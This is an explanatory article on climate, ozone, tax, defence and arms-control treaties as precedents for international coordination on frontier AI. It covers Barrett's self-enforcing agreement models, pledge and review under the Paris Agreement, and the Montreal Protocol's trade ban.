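# Tax, climate and defence agreements as precedents for international coordination on AI

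## What problem do these treaties try to solve?

Governments have made international agreements to cut greenhouse gases, protect the ozone layer, tax multinational companies, share the cost of defence and limit weapons. Some worked well, while others changed little. They now serve as precedents in the debate over whether states could agree on and keep to common rules or limits for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time).

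Tax, climate and defence agreements all try to solve a similar problem. The states involved would be better off if they all acted, or all held back, but each would prefer to leave the burden to the others, and no world government can compel them to share it.

Economists analyse this difficulty using the idea of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A stable climate is a public good, because a country that burns as much coal as it likes still benefits from other countries' emission cuts. Benefiting from a public good while leaving others to provide it is called free-riding. Within a country, the government can deal with free-riding by taxing people to pay for the good. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, pointed out that nobody can do this between countries, so the world often gets too little of such goods, or none. He counted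 safe superintelligent AI among these goods.

### The five precedents

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the main global climate treaty, and nearly every country belongs to it. Each country sets its own emissions target and the others examine it, but there are no penalties. This design, called pledge and review, is relevant to AI mostly as a way to get reluctant governments to join an agreement at all.

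The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and bans trade in them with countries outside the treaty. It is the usual example of a global agreement that worked, and a similar trade ban might be one way to put pressure on countries that refuse to join an agreement on AI.

The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries and territories endorsed in outline in 2021, aims to make large multinationals pay at least 15 per cent on their profits wherever they report them. Countries had been undercutting one another's tax rates to attract companies. A government considering strict AI rules similarly worries that developers might move somewhere with weaker rules.

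Members of the military alliance NATO have promised one another to spend a set share of national income on defence. The target was 2 per cent for many years, and in 2025 the allies raised it to 5 per cent by 2035, counting some related spending. The targets address burden-sharing, the question of how allies divide the cost of a common defence. Friendly governments would face the same question if they paid jointly for AI safety or security.

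Arms limits between rivals, above all the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, are the closest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Each side holds back only if the other does, and each wants a way to check that the other is complying. A state that cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival, may also turn down a deal that would leave it better off.

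### Participation, compliance and depth

An agreement can fail in more than one way, so three measures are useful. Participation is how many states join, compliance is whether they do what they promised, and depth is how far the promise goes beyond what they would have done anyway.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a climate treaty must attract wide participation, ensure compliance and require large enough emissions cuts, all at once. He argued that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, failed on all three. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but its emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its target. The targets were so modest that global emissions would have kept rising even if every country had joined and complied.

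A treaty can fairly easily do well on one measure, such as participation, by doing worse on another, such as depth. After the United States announced that it would not ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their carbon "sinks", such as forests, before they would ratify. Granting that credit raised participation but reduced depth. The 1992 UN climate convention, on which Kyoto was built, is a more extreme case. Barrett described participation in it as nearly full and compliance as perfect, but the convention does not require any country to cut emissions.

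### An example with ten states

Barrett explains why it is so hard to get all three with a theory of self-enforcing agreements, which he first set out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). An agreement is self-enforcing if, with no world government to compel countries to stay or join, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the theory, which a small example can illustrate.

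Suppose ten identical states share a problem. Acting costs a state 3.5 and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone therefore loses 2.5. If all ten act, each pays 3.5 and receives 10, for a gain of 6.5 each, or 65 in total.

Whatever the others do, though, any single state saves 2.5 by not acting, so without an agreement nobody acts and nobody gains anything. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in game theory in which each player's best choice leads to a bad result for all of them.

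In Barrett's model, states can negotiate a treaty, and each first decides whether to join. The members then jointly choose what is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself, which is never to act. This assumes, for now, that members keep their word.

With three members, each would pay 3.5 and receive 3, so the group would do better by doing nothing. With four, each pays 3.5 and receives 4, so they act and gain 0.5 each. The six outsiders receive 4 each and pay nothing, which brings the total net gain for all ten to 26.

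This agreement is stable in both directions:

- **No member leaves.** If one of the four left, the remaining three would lose 0.5 each by acting. They would stop, and the state that left would end up with zero instead of 0.5.
- **No outsider joins.** A fifth member would pay 3.5 and receive 5, a gain of 1.5. By staying outside it gets 4.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit that action gives each state. Here that ratio is 3.5, so the stable number is four.

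A threat by all ten signatories to scrap the agreement if any state left would not be credible. If states believed it, each would be choosing between 6.5 for staying and zero for leaving. But once one state had left, the other nine would gain 5.5 each by carrying on and nothing by scrapping the agreement, so they would carry on and the state that left would get 9. Barrett's model allows only threats that the states making them would still want to carry out when the time came. Older results in game theory, in which patient states can sustain cooperation in groups of any size, allow threats that the group would later prefer to drop.

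The formula also has an awkward consequence, which appears when only the cost of acting changes.

| Cost of acting | Stable number of members | Total gain under the agreement | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When action is cheap and full cooperation would be worth the most, only two of the ten states sign, and they secure a fifth of the possible gain. All ten sign only when cooperation brings little benefit. Few sign when action is cheap because even a small group then gains from continuing alone, so it cannot credibly threaten to punish a state that leaves. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing agreements can sustain cooperation among all states only where the total gains from cooperation are small.

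### Does cheating matter more than staying out?

In the example, members keep their word. Barrett thought this assumption made little difference. He explained in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as it would outside the agreement. A punishment strong enough to stop states leaving should therefore also stop them cheating.

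The four members could deter cheating by punishing it. Suppose one member secretly does nothing for a year while the other three act. It gets 3 that year instead of 0.5. The others then refuse to act until the cheat has acted alone for a year, so it loses 2.5. Over the two years it gets 0.5 in total, instead of the 1 it would have got by acting both years. The other three each get 1 during the punishment year, because they benefit from the cheat's action without acting themselves. They would have got only 0.5 each by forgiving the cheat immediately, so they have good reason to carry out the punishment. With ten members the same punishment would fail, because the nine others would each get 1 that year instead of 6.5.

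In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory of climate agreements, Harstad (2024) suggests instead that compliance is arguably the harder problem. Other states know at once when a state refuses to join, and do less in response, but when a member cheats they carry on as promised until they find out. How much this matters depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. If the cheat in the example goes unnoticed, it collects 3 every year. Barrett's view seems about right for emissions that countries can measure reasonably well, but Harstad's concern carries more weight where the forbidden activity is easy to hide.

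### Broad and shallow, or deep and small

Real states can choose how much to contribute, not just whether to. Harstad models this choice, with each further step costing more than the last. Members of a larger group promise more because they take account of the benefit to more partners, so membership becomes more costly as the group grows. In this model, the largest stable agreement has three members, whatever the particular costs and benefits.

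The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement include nearly every country, although the theory predicts that only small agreements are stable. This mismatch is known in the literature as the "paradox of international agreements". Part of the explanation may be that large agreements require less of their members. Harstad uses a number, *w*, for the weight each member gives to the other members' interests when it makes its promise. It runs from 0, where members promise only what suits themselves, to 1, where they promise what is best for the whole group. The largest stable membership is then 1 + 2/*w*, which is three members when *w* is 1, five when it is one half, and twenty-one when it is one tenth.

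Agreements tend to have either many members with weak commitments or few members with strong ones. Harstad interprets the move from Kyoto to Paris as a shift from the second kind to the first. Only 37 countries ended up with binding cuts under Kyoto, whereas nearly all countries made pledges under Paris, but each chose its own. In his model, the extra members can more than make up for the weaker promises, provided that there are enough important countries left to recruit and that few would have joined a stricter agreement anyway.

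Foresight may also help keep larger agreements together. In the basic theory, a state considering whether to leave expects the others to stay as long as they still benefit from staying. Harstad describes models in which it instead expects others to leave too, and states that leave cannot rejoin. In the ten-state example, this makes an agreement of eight stable, as well as one of four. Each of the eight gains 4.5. If one left, others would follow one by one until four remained, and the first to leave would end up with 4. This result is more encouraging than Barrett's, but it depends on governments thinking several moves ahead and trusting their rivals to do the same.

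Otherwise, something has to change the payoffs. In the ten-state example, staying out saves a state 2.5, so a trade penalty of more than 2.5 on each outsider would bring in all ten, as long as the members were willing to impose it.

These models leave out a lot. Barrett's states are identical, for example, while real states differ greatly in size and in what they stand to lose. Barrett's states also care only about their own payoffs. In the stable agreement, each member gains 0.5 and each outsider gains 4, so a state that cared about its position relative to a main rival would have a serious objection if that rival stayed outside.

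### Whose effort counts

In the ten-state example, every contribution adds the same amount to the total, but many public goods work differently. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) observed that economists had usually assumed the supply of a public good to be the sum of all contributions. He described two important alternatives, in which supply depends on the smallest contribution or on the largest.

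Climate change mitigation depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest contributor, because a virus that survives in one country can spread again to the rest. Defence against a large asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful deflection protects every country.

These differences change what an agreement has to do. Suppose acting still costs a state 3.5, and each of the ten states receives 10 once the good exists. If the good exists only when all ten act, free-riding stops being attractive, because a state that stays out gets zero instead of 6.5. But if one state fails to act, perhaps because it is too poor, the other nine have each spent 3.5 for nothing. States therefore need reassurance that the others will act, and may need to help the weakest. If one state's action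 is enough, that state gains 6.5 even when nobody helps it, so some state will probably act and the argument will be over who pays.

Wulfsohn reproduces a longer list from Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, which adds goods that depend on mutual restraint. Countries provide these goods by not doing something, such as testing or acquiring nuclear weapons. Arms limits belong in this group, and Barrett considers such agreements hard to enforce because each country may have strong reasons to do what they forbid.

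A problem's type is not always obvious. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes how climate policy could become a coordination problem instead of a free-riding problem. If catastrophe began at a known level of warming, and avoiding it required cuts by both China and the United States, each would want to cut as long as it was confident the other would too. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that the temptation to free-ride returns when states are unsure where the threshold is.

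### Which of these agreements are legally binding?

Several of the best-known promises in these five precedents have no binding force in international law, although all five are commonly called treaties. A treaty in force binds the states that are party to it and requires them to carry out their obligations in good faith, a rule that *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* quotes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A political pledge creates no such duty. Model rules are a common text that countries can choose to write into their own law.

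| Agreement | Binding in international law | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | The duty to submit a new target every five years and to report on progress | Meeting the target |
| Montreal Protocol | The phase-out schedules and the ban on trade with outsiders | |
| Global minimum tax | | The main model rules, which take effect through national law (EU members have to apply them under an EU directive) |
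| NATO | The 1949 treaty, including its mutual defence clause | The spending targets |
| Nuclear arms limits | The limits in ratified treaties, such as New START (2010), while in force | Limits in treaties that never entered into force, such as SALT II (1979), and the parallel cuts that Washington and Moscow announced in 1991 |

Kyoto's emission limits, unlike the Paris targets, were binding on the countries that accepted them. Canada still withdrew from the protocol in 2011 because it found its limit too costly. A state can normally leave a treaty by giving notice, after which it no longer has to comply. By contrast, international law did not require any country to adopt the model rules for the minimum tax, but where a parliament has passed them, companies owe the tax like any other.

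## Has the Paris Agreement reduced emissions?

The Paris Agreement has probably made global emissions somewhat lower than they would otherwise have been, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Emissions are still near their record high. Researchers now project less warming than they did in 2015, though much of the improvement comes from cheap solar and wind power and from policies that governments might well have adopted anyway.

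### Why binding targets gave way to pledges

Kyoto's emission limits applied only to rich countries, which was a problem from the start. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the treaty, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also requiring action from developing countries. China and India refused to accept limits, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the warming. After China became the largest emitter in the mid-2000s, Kyoto limited neither of the two biggest emitters, China and the United States.

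Kyoto's penalty was also weak. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But each country had to agree to its own next target, so it could hold out for one loose enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse a target altogether. Japan and Russia declined targets for the second period, which began in 2013.

Governments tried and failed to agree on a broader binding treaty in Copenhagen in 2009. They came away with a list of targets that each country had chosen for itself, and the Paris Agreement made this improvised arrangement permanent. China could join on those terms. So could the United States, because President Obama could accept the agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate as long as it created no binding emissions target. In the last hours of the Paris conference, American officials noticed that the draft said rich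 countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts, and they successfully insisted on "should" instead.

### How the agreement works

The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Every five years, each government submits a new pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution", which should be stronger than the last. Pledges are hard to compare because governments choose the type of target as well as its size. Some promise an absolute cut in emissions, while others promise a cut relative to a forecast or to the size of their economy.

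Most countries have to report on their emissions and progress every two years. Technical experts check the reports, and other governments can ask questions about them. The agreement's compliance committee can only advise and encourage.

Every five years, governments also assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", which does not grade individual countries. They completed the first in 2023 at COP28 in Dubai, that year's meeting of the countries that belong to the 1992 climate convention. They agreed for the first time to "transition away" from fossil fuels, and to triple renewable energy capacity by 2030. The next pledges, with targets for 2035, were meant to take account of these conclusions.

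The targets are not binding, but each government must pursue policies aimed at meeting its own. The International Court of Justice said in a 2025 advisory opinion that this requires a serious effort, and that governments are not completely free to choose weak targets. The opinion is not binding. A country can also leave the agreement on one year's notice, although none could give notice during the first three years.

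The five-year cycle lets governments raise their targets as technology improves, but they may invest less in renewable energy if they expect frequent renegotiation. Harstad explains that a country which has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask more of it in the next round. In his models, the drop in investment can be large enough to make a short agreement worse than none. The effect is probably weaker under Paris than in a Kyoto-style negotiation, because a government that sets its own target can ignore what its partners ask for.

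### Emissions and targets since 2015

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' promises with the agreement's goals each year. In the October 2026 edition, excerpted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP estimated that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, counting each gas by its warming effect. This was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty of 5.5 billion tonnes either way. Emissions from fossil fuels were still rising. The total fell only because emissions from land use fell, partly due to fewer wildfires.

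However, emissions growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes.

UNEP and Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project that assesses governments' climate policies, both project how much the world will warm by the end of the century. The UNEP figures below are those reported in The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), and Climate Action Tracker's come from its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

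| What governments do | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

A net-zero target is a country's promise that by some date, often around 2050, it will remove as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits. The most optimistic warming projections depend on countries keeping these promises, most of which fall due long after the politicians who made them have left office. Meeting the targets with earlier deadlines would lower warming by only 0.1 or 0.2°C compared with current policies.

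UNEP also concluded that it is too late to avoid exceeding 1.5°C. It now measures pledges against a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Following that scenario would have only about a 50 per cent chance of success and would require removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The new pledges fall well short of the cuts needed for that scenario and of those needed to stay below 2°C.

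| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Many governments also missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 targets. Only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced one by a later deadline at the end of September, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Those 60 accounted for about 63 per cent of global emissions. About two thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges by the time of UNEP's 2026 report.

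Compliance figures can make the agreement look more effective than it is, because a government can meet a weak target without changing its policies. In a summary of the UNEP report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) noted that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track have typically set targets much weaker than what their current trends would achieve anyway.

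### The two US withdrawals

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, but the three-year rule and the notice period kept it a member until November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021, so the absence lasted less than four months. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

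Before the second American withdrawal took effect, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming. Climate Action Tracker calculated 0.06 to 0.07°C. Both estimates come from removing the American targets from the projections, so they include the full effect of targets that the United States might have missed even as a member. They do not measure how much the withdrawal raised American emissions.

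No other country left after the United States first withdrew, which is some evidence that an agreement can survive the defection of a large member. But the Paris Agreement requires so little that staying in it is easy, and the other members had few ways to penalize the United States for leaving.

### Why did COP31 end without a deal?

The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, was the first since 2009 to end without a "cover decision", the overall political statement that governments usually agree on. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules for such matters, so they decide by consensus, which means a small group of countries can block a text that most others want.

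The proposed text, the "Antalya Pact", reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and aimed for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035. However, Puja Das reported in *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Down To Earth, 2026) that it did not explicitly mention the transition away from fossil fuels that governments had agreed to in Dubai, and that it supported a huge expansion of carbon capture. Critics saw this expansion as a way to go on burning fossil fuels. In the final hours, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

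Sources disagree about who was to blame for the deadlock. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, for blocking any language on fossil fuels, and says that more than 130 parties refused to accept a text without such language. *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries, blames the EU instead. It reports that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises on climate finance, and that negotiating groups with more than 100 members in total did not support the EU's demand. Neither count is very secure, because the European Parliament belongs to one side of the dispute and Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed sources. Both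 accounts agree that the talks deadlocked over fossil fuels.

The collapse did not change any country's existing pledge, and governments still adopted decisions on other matters, including climate adaptation. They also failed to agree on guidance about what future pledges should contain, and postponed it to the next conference. This delay may matter more than the lost political statement, because review works badly if governments cannot compare one another's pledges. Around 80 countries signed up to the electrification target outside the formal talks, which require consensus.

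### How much of the improvement is due to Paris?

In 2015, most projections of warming under the policies of the time were between 3 and 4°C. They are now a little under 3°C. UNEP has said the agreement played a key role in lowering them, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), but this claim is difficult to test.

Researchers normally measure a treaty's effect by comparing its members with similar countries outside it. This is nearly impossible for the Paris Agreement because almost every country joined within a few years. The United States has been outside for short periods, but the government that left was also dismantling climate policy at home, so a rise in American emissions would not show the effect of leaving. Barrett (2015) warned in a lecture before governments adopted the agreement that there would be no way to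 observe what would have happened without it.

A simple comparison of emissions before and after 2015 would overstate the Paris Agreement's effect. Solar panels had already become much cheaper by then, largely because Germany had subsidised demand and China had expanded production. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have since grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. It also attributed part of the fall in projected warming in its 2025 figures to changes in its methods.

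Cheap clean technology also makes it easier for governments to keep their promises to cut emissions. In Harstad's models, a country that can get its energy from renewables has less reason to break such a promise. If a government meets its target after solar power becomes the cheapest option, its emissions might have fallen nearly as much without the target.

However, there are some reasons to think Paris helped. It set a goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and many governments later adopted net-zero targets. Those targets account for most of the difference between the projections of 2.6°C and about 2°C, although governments have yet to adopt the policies needed to meet them. A shared long-term goal may also have given investors more confidence that demand for clean energy would grow. Some of what counts as "current policy" could therefore be a result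 of the agreement.

The Paris Agreement's process for raising ambition has achieved very little since 2021, whatever the agreement contributed earlier. The recent pledges test this process more directly, because each five-year round should noticeably improve the outlook. Climate Action Tracker found that the 2035 targets made no difference to its warming projection, which remains at 2.6°C. Its projection under current policies was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024 and has since risen to 2.7°C, mostly because of better data. UNEP also found that the pledges submitted in the past year had a negligible effect.

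Projected warming has probably fallen mostly because of cheaper technology and domestic policy. Paris probably encouraged both modestly, though nobody can yet measure its effect. This makes Paris a weaker precedent for AI than the fall in projected warming might suggest. Governments that had promised to cut emissions could turn to cheap clean energy, but there may be no similar alternative to training a more capable AI system.

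### Do people contribute more when others review their pledges?

Economists can't observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement, so they have tested pledge and review in the laboratory. Standard theory predicts that review will have no effect. If other countries can only complain about a weak pledge, a government that cares only about costs and benefits will ignore them. Economists call such complaints "cheap talk". But people often respond to approval and disapproval, so review might work better than the theory predicts.

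Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, had groups of people play a game with the same basic structure as the Paris Agreement. The players chose a target for their group, and each announced a pledge. They then decided how much to contribute to a public good, and were free to give less than they had pledged. The researchers compared groups that had a review process, in which players could express approval or disapproval of one another, with groups that had none.

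In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, review was more likely to raise players' targets and pledges than their actual contributions. Where average contributions did rise, the increase was relatively small. The players apparently cared about looking cooperative, but announcing a higher number was cheaper than paying more. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that governments should start developing other kinds of agreement alongside Paris.

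A later experiment, reported in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021), tested two ways of building cooperation over time. One was pledge and review, and the other was to start with an easier problem so that players could learn to trust each other. Neither improved cooperation, although pledge and review seemed to offer some protection against it getting worse.

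Some laboratory results are positive. When experimenters tested a simplified version of Harstad's model of pledge and review, people cooperated more, even in conditions where the theory predicted no improvement. The experimenters suggested that pledging let willing players find out, without risk, whether their partners were also willing to cooperate. The effect of pledge and review thus seems to depend on the details of the procedure.

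Unlike emissions data, these experiments can isolate the effect of review, but their players are not much like governments. Players risk small sums and answer only to themselves. Governments face voters, companies and courts, any of which might use an international pledge to demand action at home, so review could be more effective than it is in the laboratory. It could also be less effective, because a minister who is embarrassed at a conference may still be unable to get a law through parliament.

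### Is free-riding really the problem?

The theory of self-enforcing agreements treats each country as a single decision-maker that would like others to bear the cost of cutting emissions. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think climate policy is weak mainly because of conflict within countries over who pays. Coal companies, heavy industry and the regions that depend on them stand to lose a great deal, and they fight policies that would benefit clean energy firms and people exposed to climate damage.

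Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed the evidence for the free-riding account using quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers. They argued that if free-riding were the main constraint, governments would base their climate policies on what other countries do, and would do little unless a treaty restrained free-riders. They found that governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether such a treaty existed. They also noted that much of the evidence for free-riding fits their own explanation equally well. For example, a government might do nothing because it fears its coal industry or because it is leaving emissions cuts to others, and outside observers would see the same inaction in both cases.

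The history of US membership fits their argument. Between 2016 and 2026 the United States joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again as the presidency passed between the parties. Its share of the benefits from a stable climate and its opportunity to free-ride hardly changed in that time.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected in their reply, *Comment*, that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested predictions that the theory does not make. Models of collective action do not generally imply that countries will copy one another, or that they will do nothing without a treaty.

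A variation on the ten-state example shows why. Suppose each state can take many small steps, each of which gives every state a benefit of 1. A state's first step costs it 0.4, its second 0.8, its third 1.2, and so on. A state acting alone will take two steps, because each costs less than the 1 it gets back, and will stop before the third. It will do this whatever the other nine do, so these two steps involve no reciprocity and require no treaty. But free-riding is still severe, because the group would gain from each state taking 24 steps, the last of which costs 9.6 and produces total benefits of 10.

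The reply is right about the theory, so the existence of some national climate policies does not show that free-riding is unimportant. But the reply does not show that free-riding is the main obstacle. Free-riding and domestic conflict are compatible explanations. Domestic conflict seems to better explain why some governments do much more than others and why policy changes so sharply after an election. Free-riding may help explain why even governments that want to act promise less than the problem requires.

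The kind of agreement that would help depends on whether free-riding or domestic opposition is the bigger obstacle. If governments are free-riding, the answer is to make staying out more expensive, for example with carbon border charges on imports from countries with weak policies. If they cannot overcome opposition at home, it may be more useful to compensate the workers and regions that would lose, or to make clean technology cheaper. A foreign penalty could still help by giving exporters a reason to support climate policy, but it could also let opponents present it as a foreign demand.

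## Why did the ozone treaty succeed, and can its trade penalties be copied?

The Montreal Protocol has almost ended the production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country has joined it. Its ban on trade with countries outside the treaty probably helped make membership universal. But protecting the ozone layer was also much cheaper than stopping climate change would be, and governments that have tried to attach similar penalties to greenhouse gases have met strong resistance.

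### How the treaty works

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed members to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not limit CFCs. In a blog post on the treaty's history, Jehn suggests governments found these arrangements easier to discuss because they involved no cuts.

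Two months after the convention, British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richer countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes this as a compromise between an American proposal to cut emissions by 95 per cent and a European one to freeze them.

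The treaty limits each country's consumption as well as its production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its limits by closing its factories and buying CFCs from abroad. Members may not trade the chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. Negotiators also planned to extend the ban to goods made using CFCs but not containing them, but experts judged that impracticable.

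Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 members also created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. It had received $2.27 billion by mid-2007, according to Barrett.

The treaty is also unusually easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and technical experts regularly review the damage to the ozone layer and the available substitutes. Members can then speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the new schedule binds all of them without further ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, whereas a few countries can block a decision at the UN climate talks. In 1990 members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

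Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The latest, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers had adopted HFCs as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

### What it achieved

Countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls, according to the magazine Geographical. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. A 2022 scientific assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

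The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. A single year is weak evidence because the hole also varies with the weather, but the long-term decline in ozone-depleting chemicals is clear.

The treaty has also slowed global warming, since CFCs are greenhouse gases. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 the treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

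### How a trade ban creates a tipping point

To see what a trade ban can do, suppose we add one to the ten-state example. Acting still costs a state 3.5 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1, but each outsider now also loses 0.5 for every member that stops trading with it. Members lose nothing from the ban.

| Members so far | Outsider's gain from staying out, no ban | Outsider's gain from staying out, with ban | Outsider's gain from joining |
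|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Without the ban, an outsider is always 2.5 better off staying out. With the ban, staying out becomes less attractive as membership grows. An outsider still prefers to stay out when there are four members, but it is indifferent at five and prefers to join at six. From then on, outsiders keep joining until all ten are members.

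Once six states have joined, free-riding is no longer a problem, because every state wants to be in the agreement. The remaining problem is getting six to join, since the agreement can get stuck at four. The trade ban then does harm, because the six outsiders lose trade and still do not join. The ten states gain 14 in total, instead of the 26 they would have gained without the ban.

A treaty can avoid this trap by taking effect only after enough states have ratified it. If the threshold is six, the first five take no risk by ratifying, since they don't have to act or restrict trade until a sixth joins. The sixth gains 2.5 by bringing the treaty into force, and the remaining four then do better inside than outside. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions, combined with a minimum number of ratifications,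 could sustain full cooperation without any country losing trade. The Montreal Protocol had such a minimum, and could take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

The assumption that members lose nothing is optimistic, because a trade ban normally hurts both sides. If a ban would hurt members too much, outsiders won't believe that members will impose it. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat of a trade ban was credible because the ban also protected members, by preventing CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

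### Was the trade ban the main reason for success?

The United States had good reason to act even if nobody else did. Sunstein reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected the treaty to cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the EPA expected the cost to be the same and the benefits to be $1,373 billion. By contrast, a state in the ten-state example loses 2.5 by acting alone.

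The EPA may have overestimated the benefits, because it counted deaths as far ahead as 2165 and may have wanted to make the treaty look worthwhile. But even if its estimate of the benefits of the United States acting alone was fifty times too high, the benefits would still have exceeded the cost. American behaviour also fits the estimates, since the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

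American action could not have protected the ozone layer for long, though, because other countries' emissions were growing. Sunstein gives these projections of the loss of ozone:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| By 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Industry also had less to lose than it first claimed. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, at first dismissed the science. It backed international limits in 1986, after progress on substitutes that it could sell instead. Sunstein thinks public relations probably played a part too, since CFCs were not especially profitable. The British producer Imperial Chemical Industries held out longer, until it also saw a market for substitutes.

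The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages ozone, suggests how much these conditions mattered. American farmers said they could not do without it and, according to Jehn, successfully lobbied for exemptions that delayed its phase-out by years. The treaty, the fund and the panels were the same as for CFCs, but this time a well-organised industry opposed the change.

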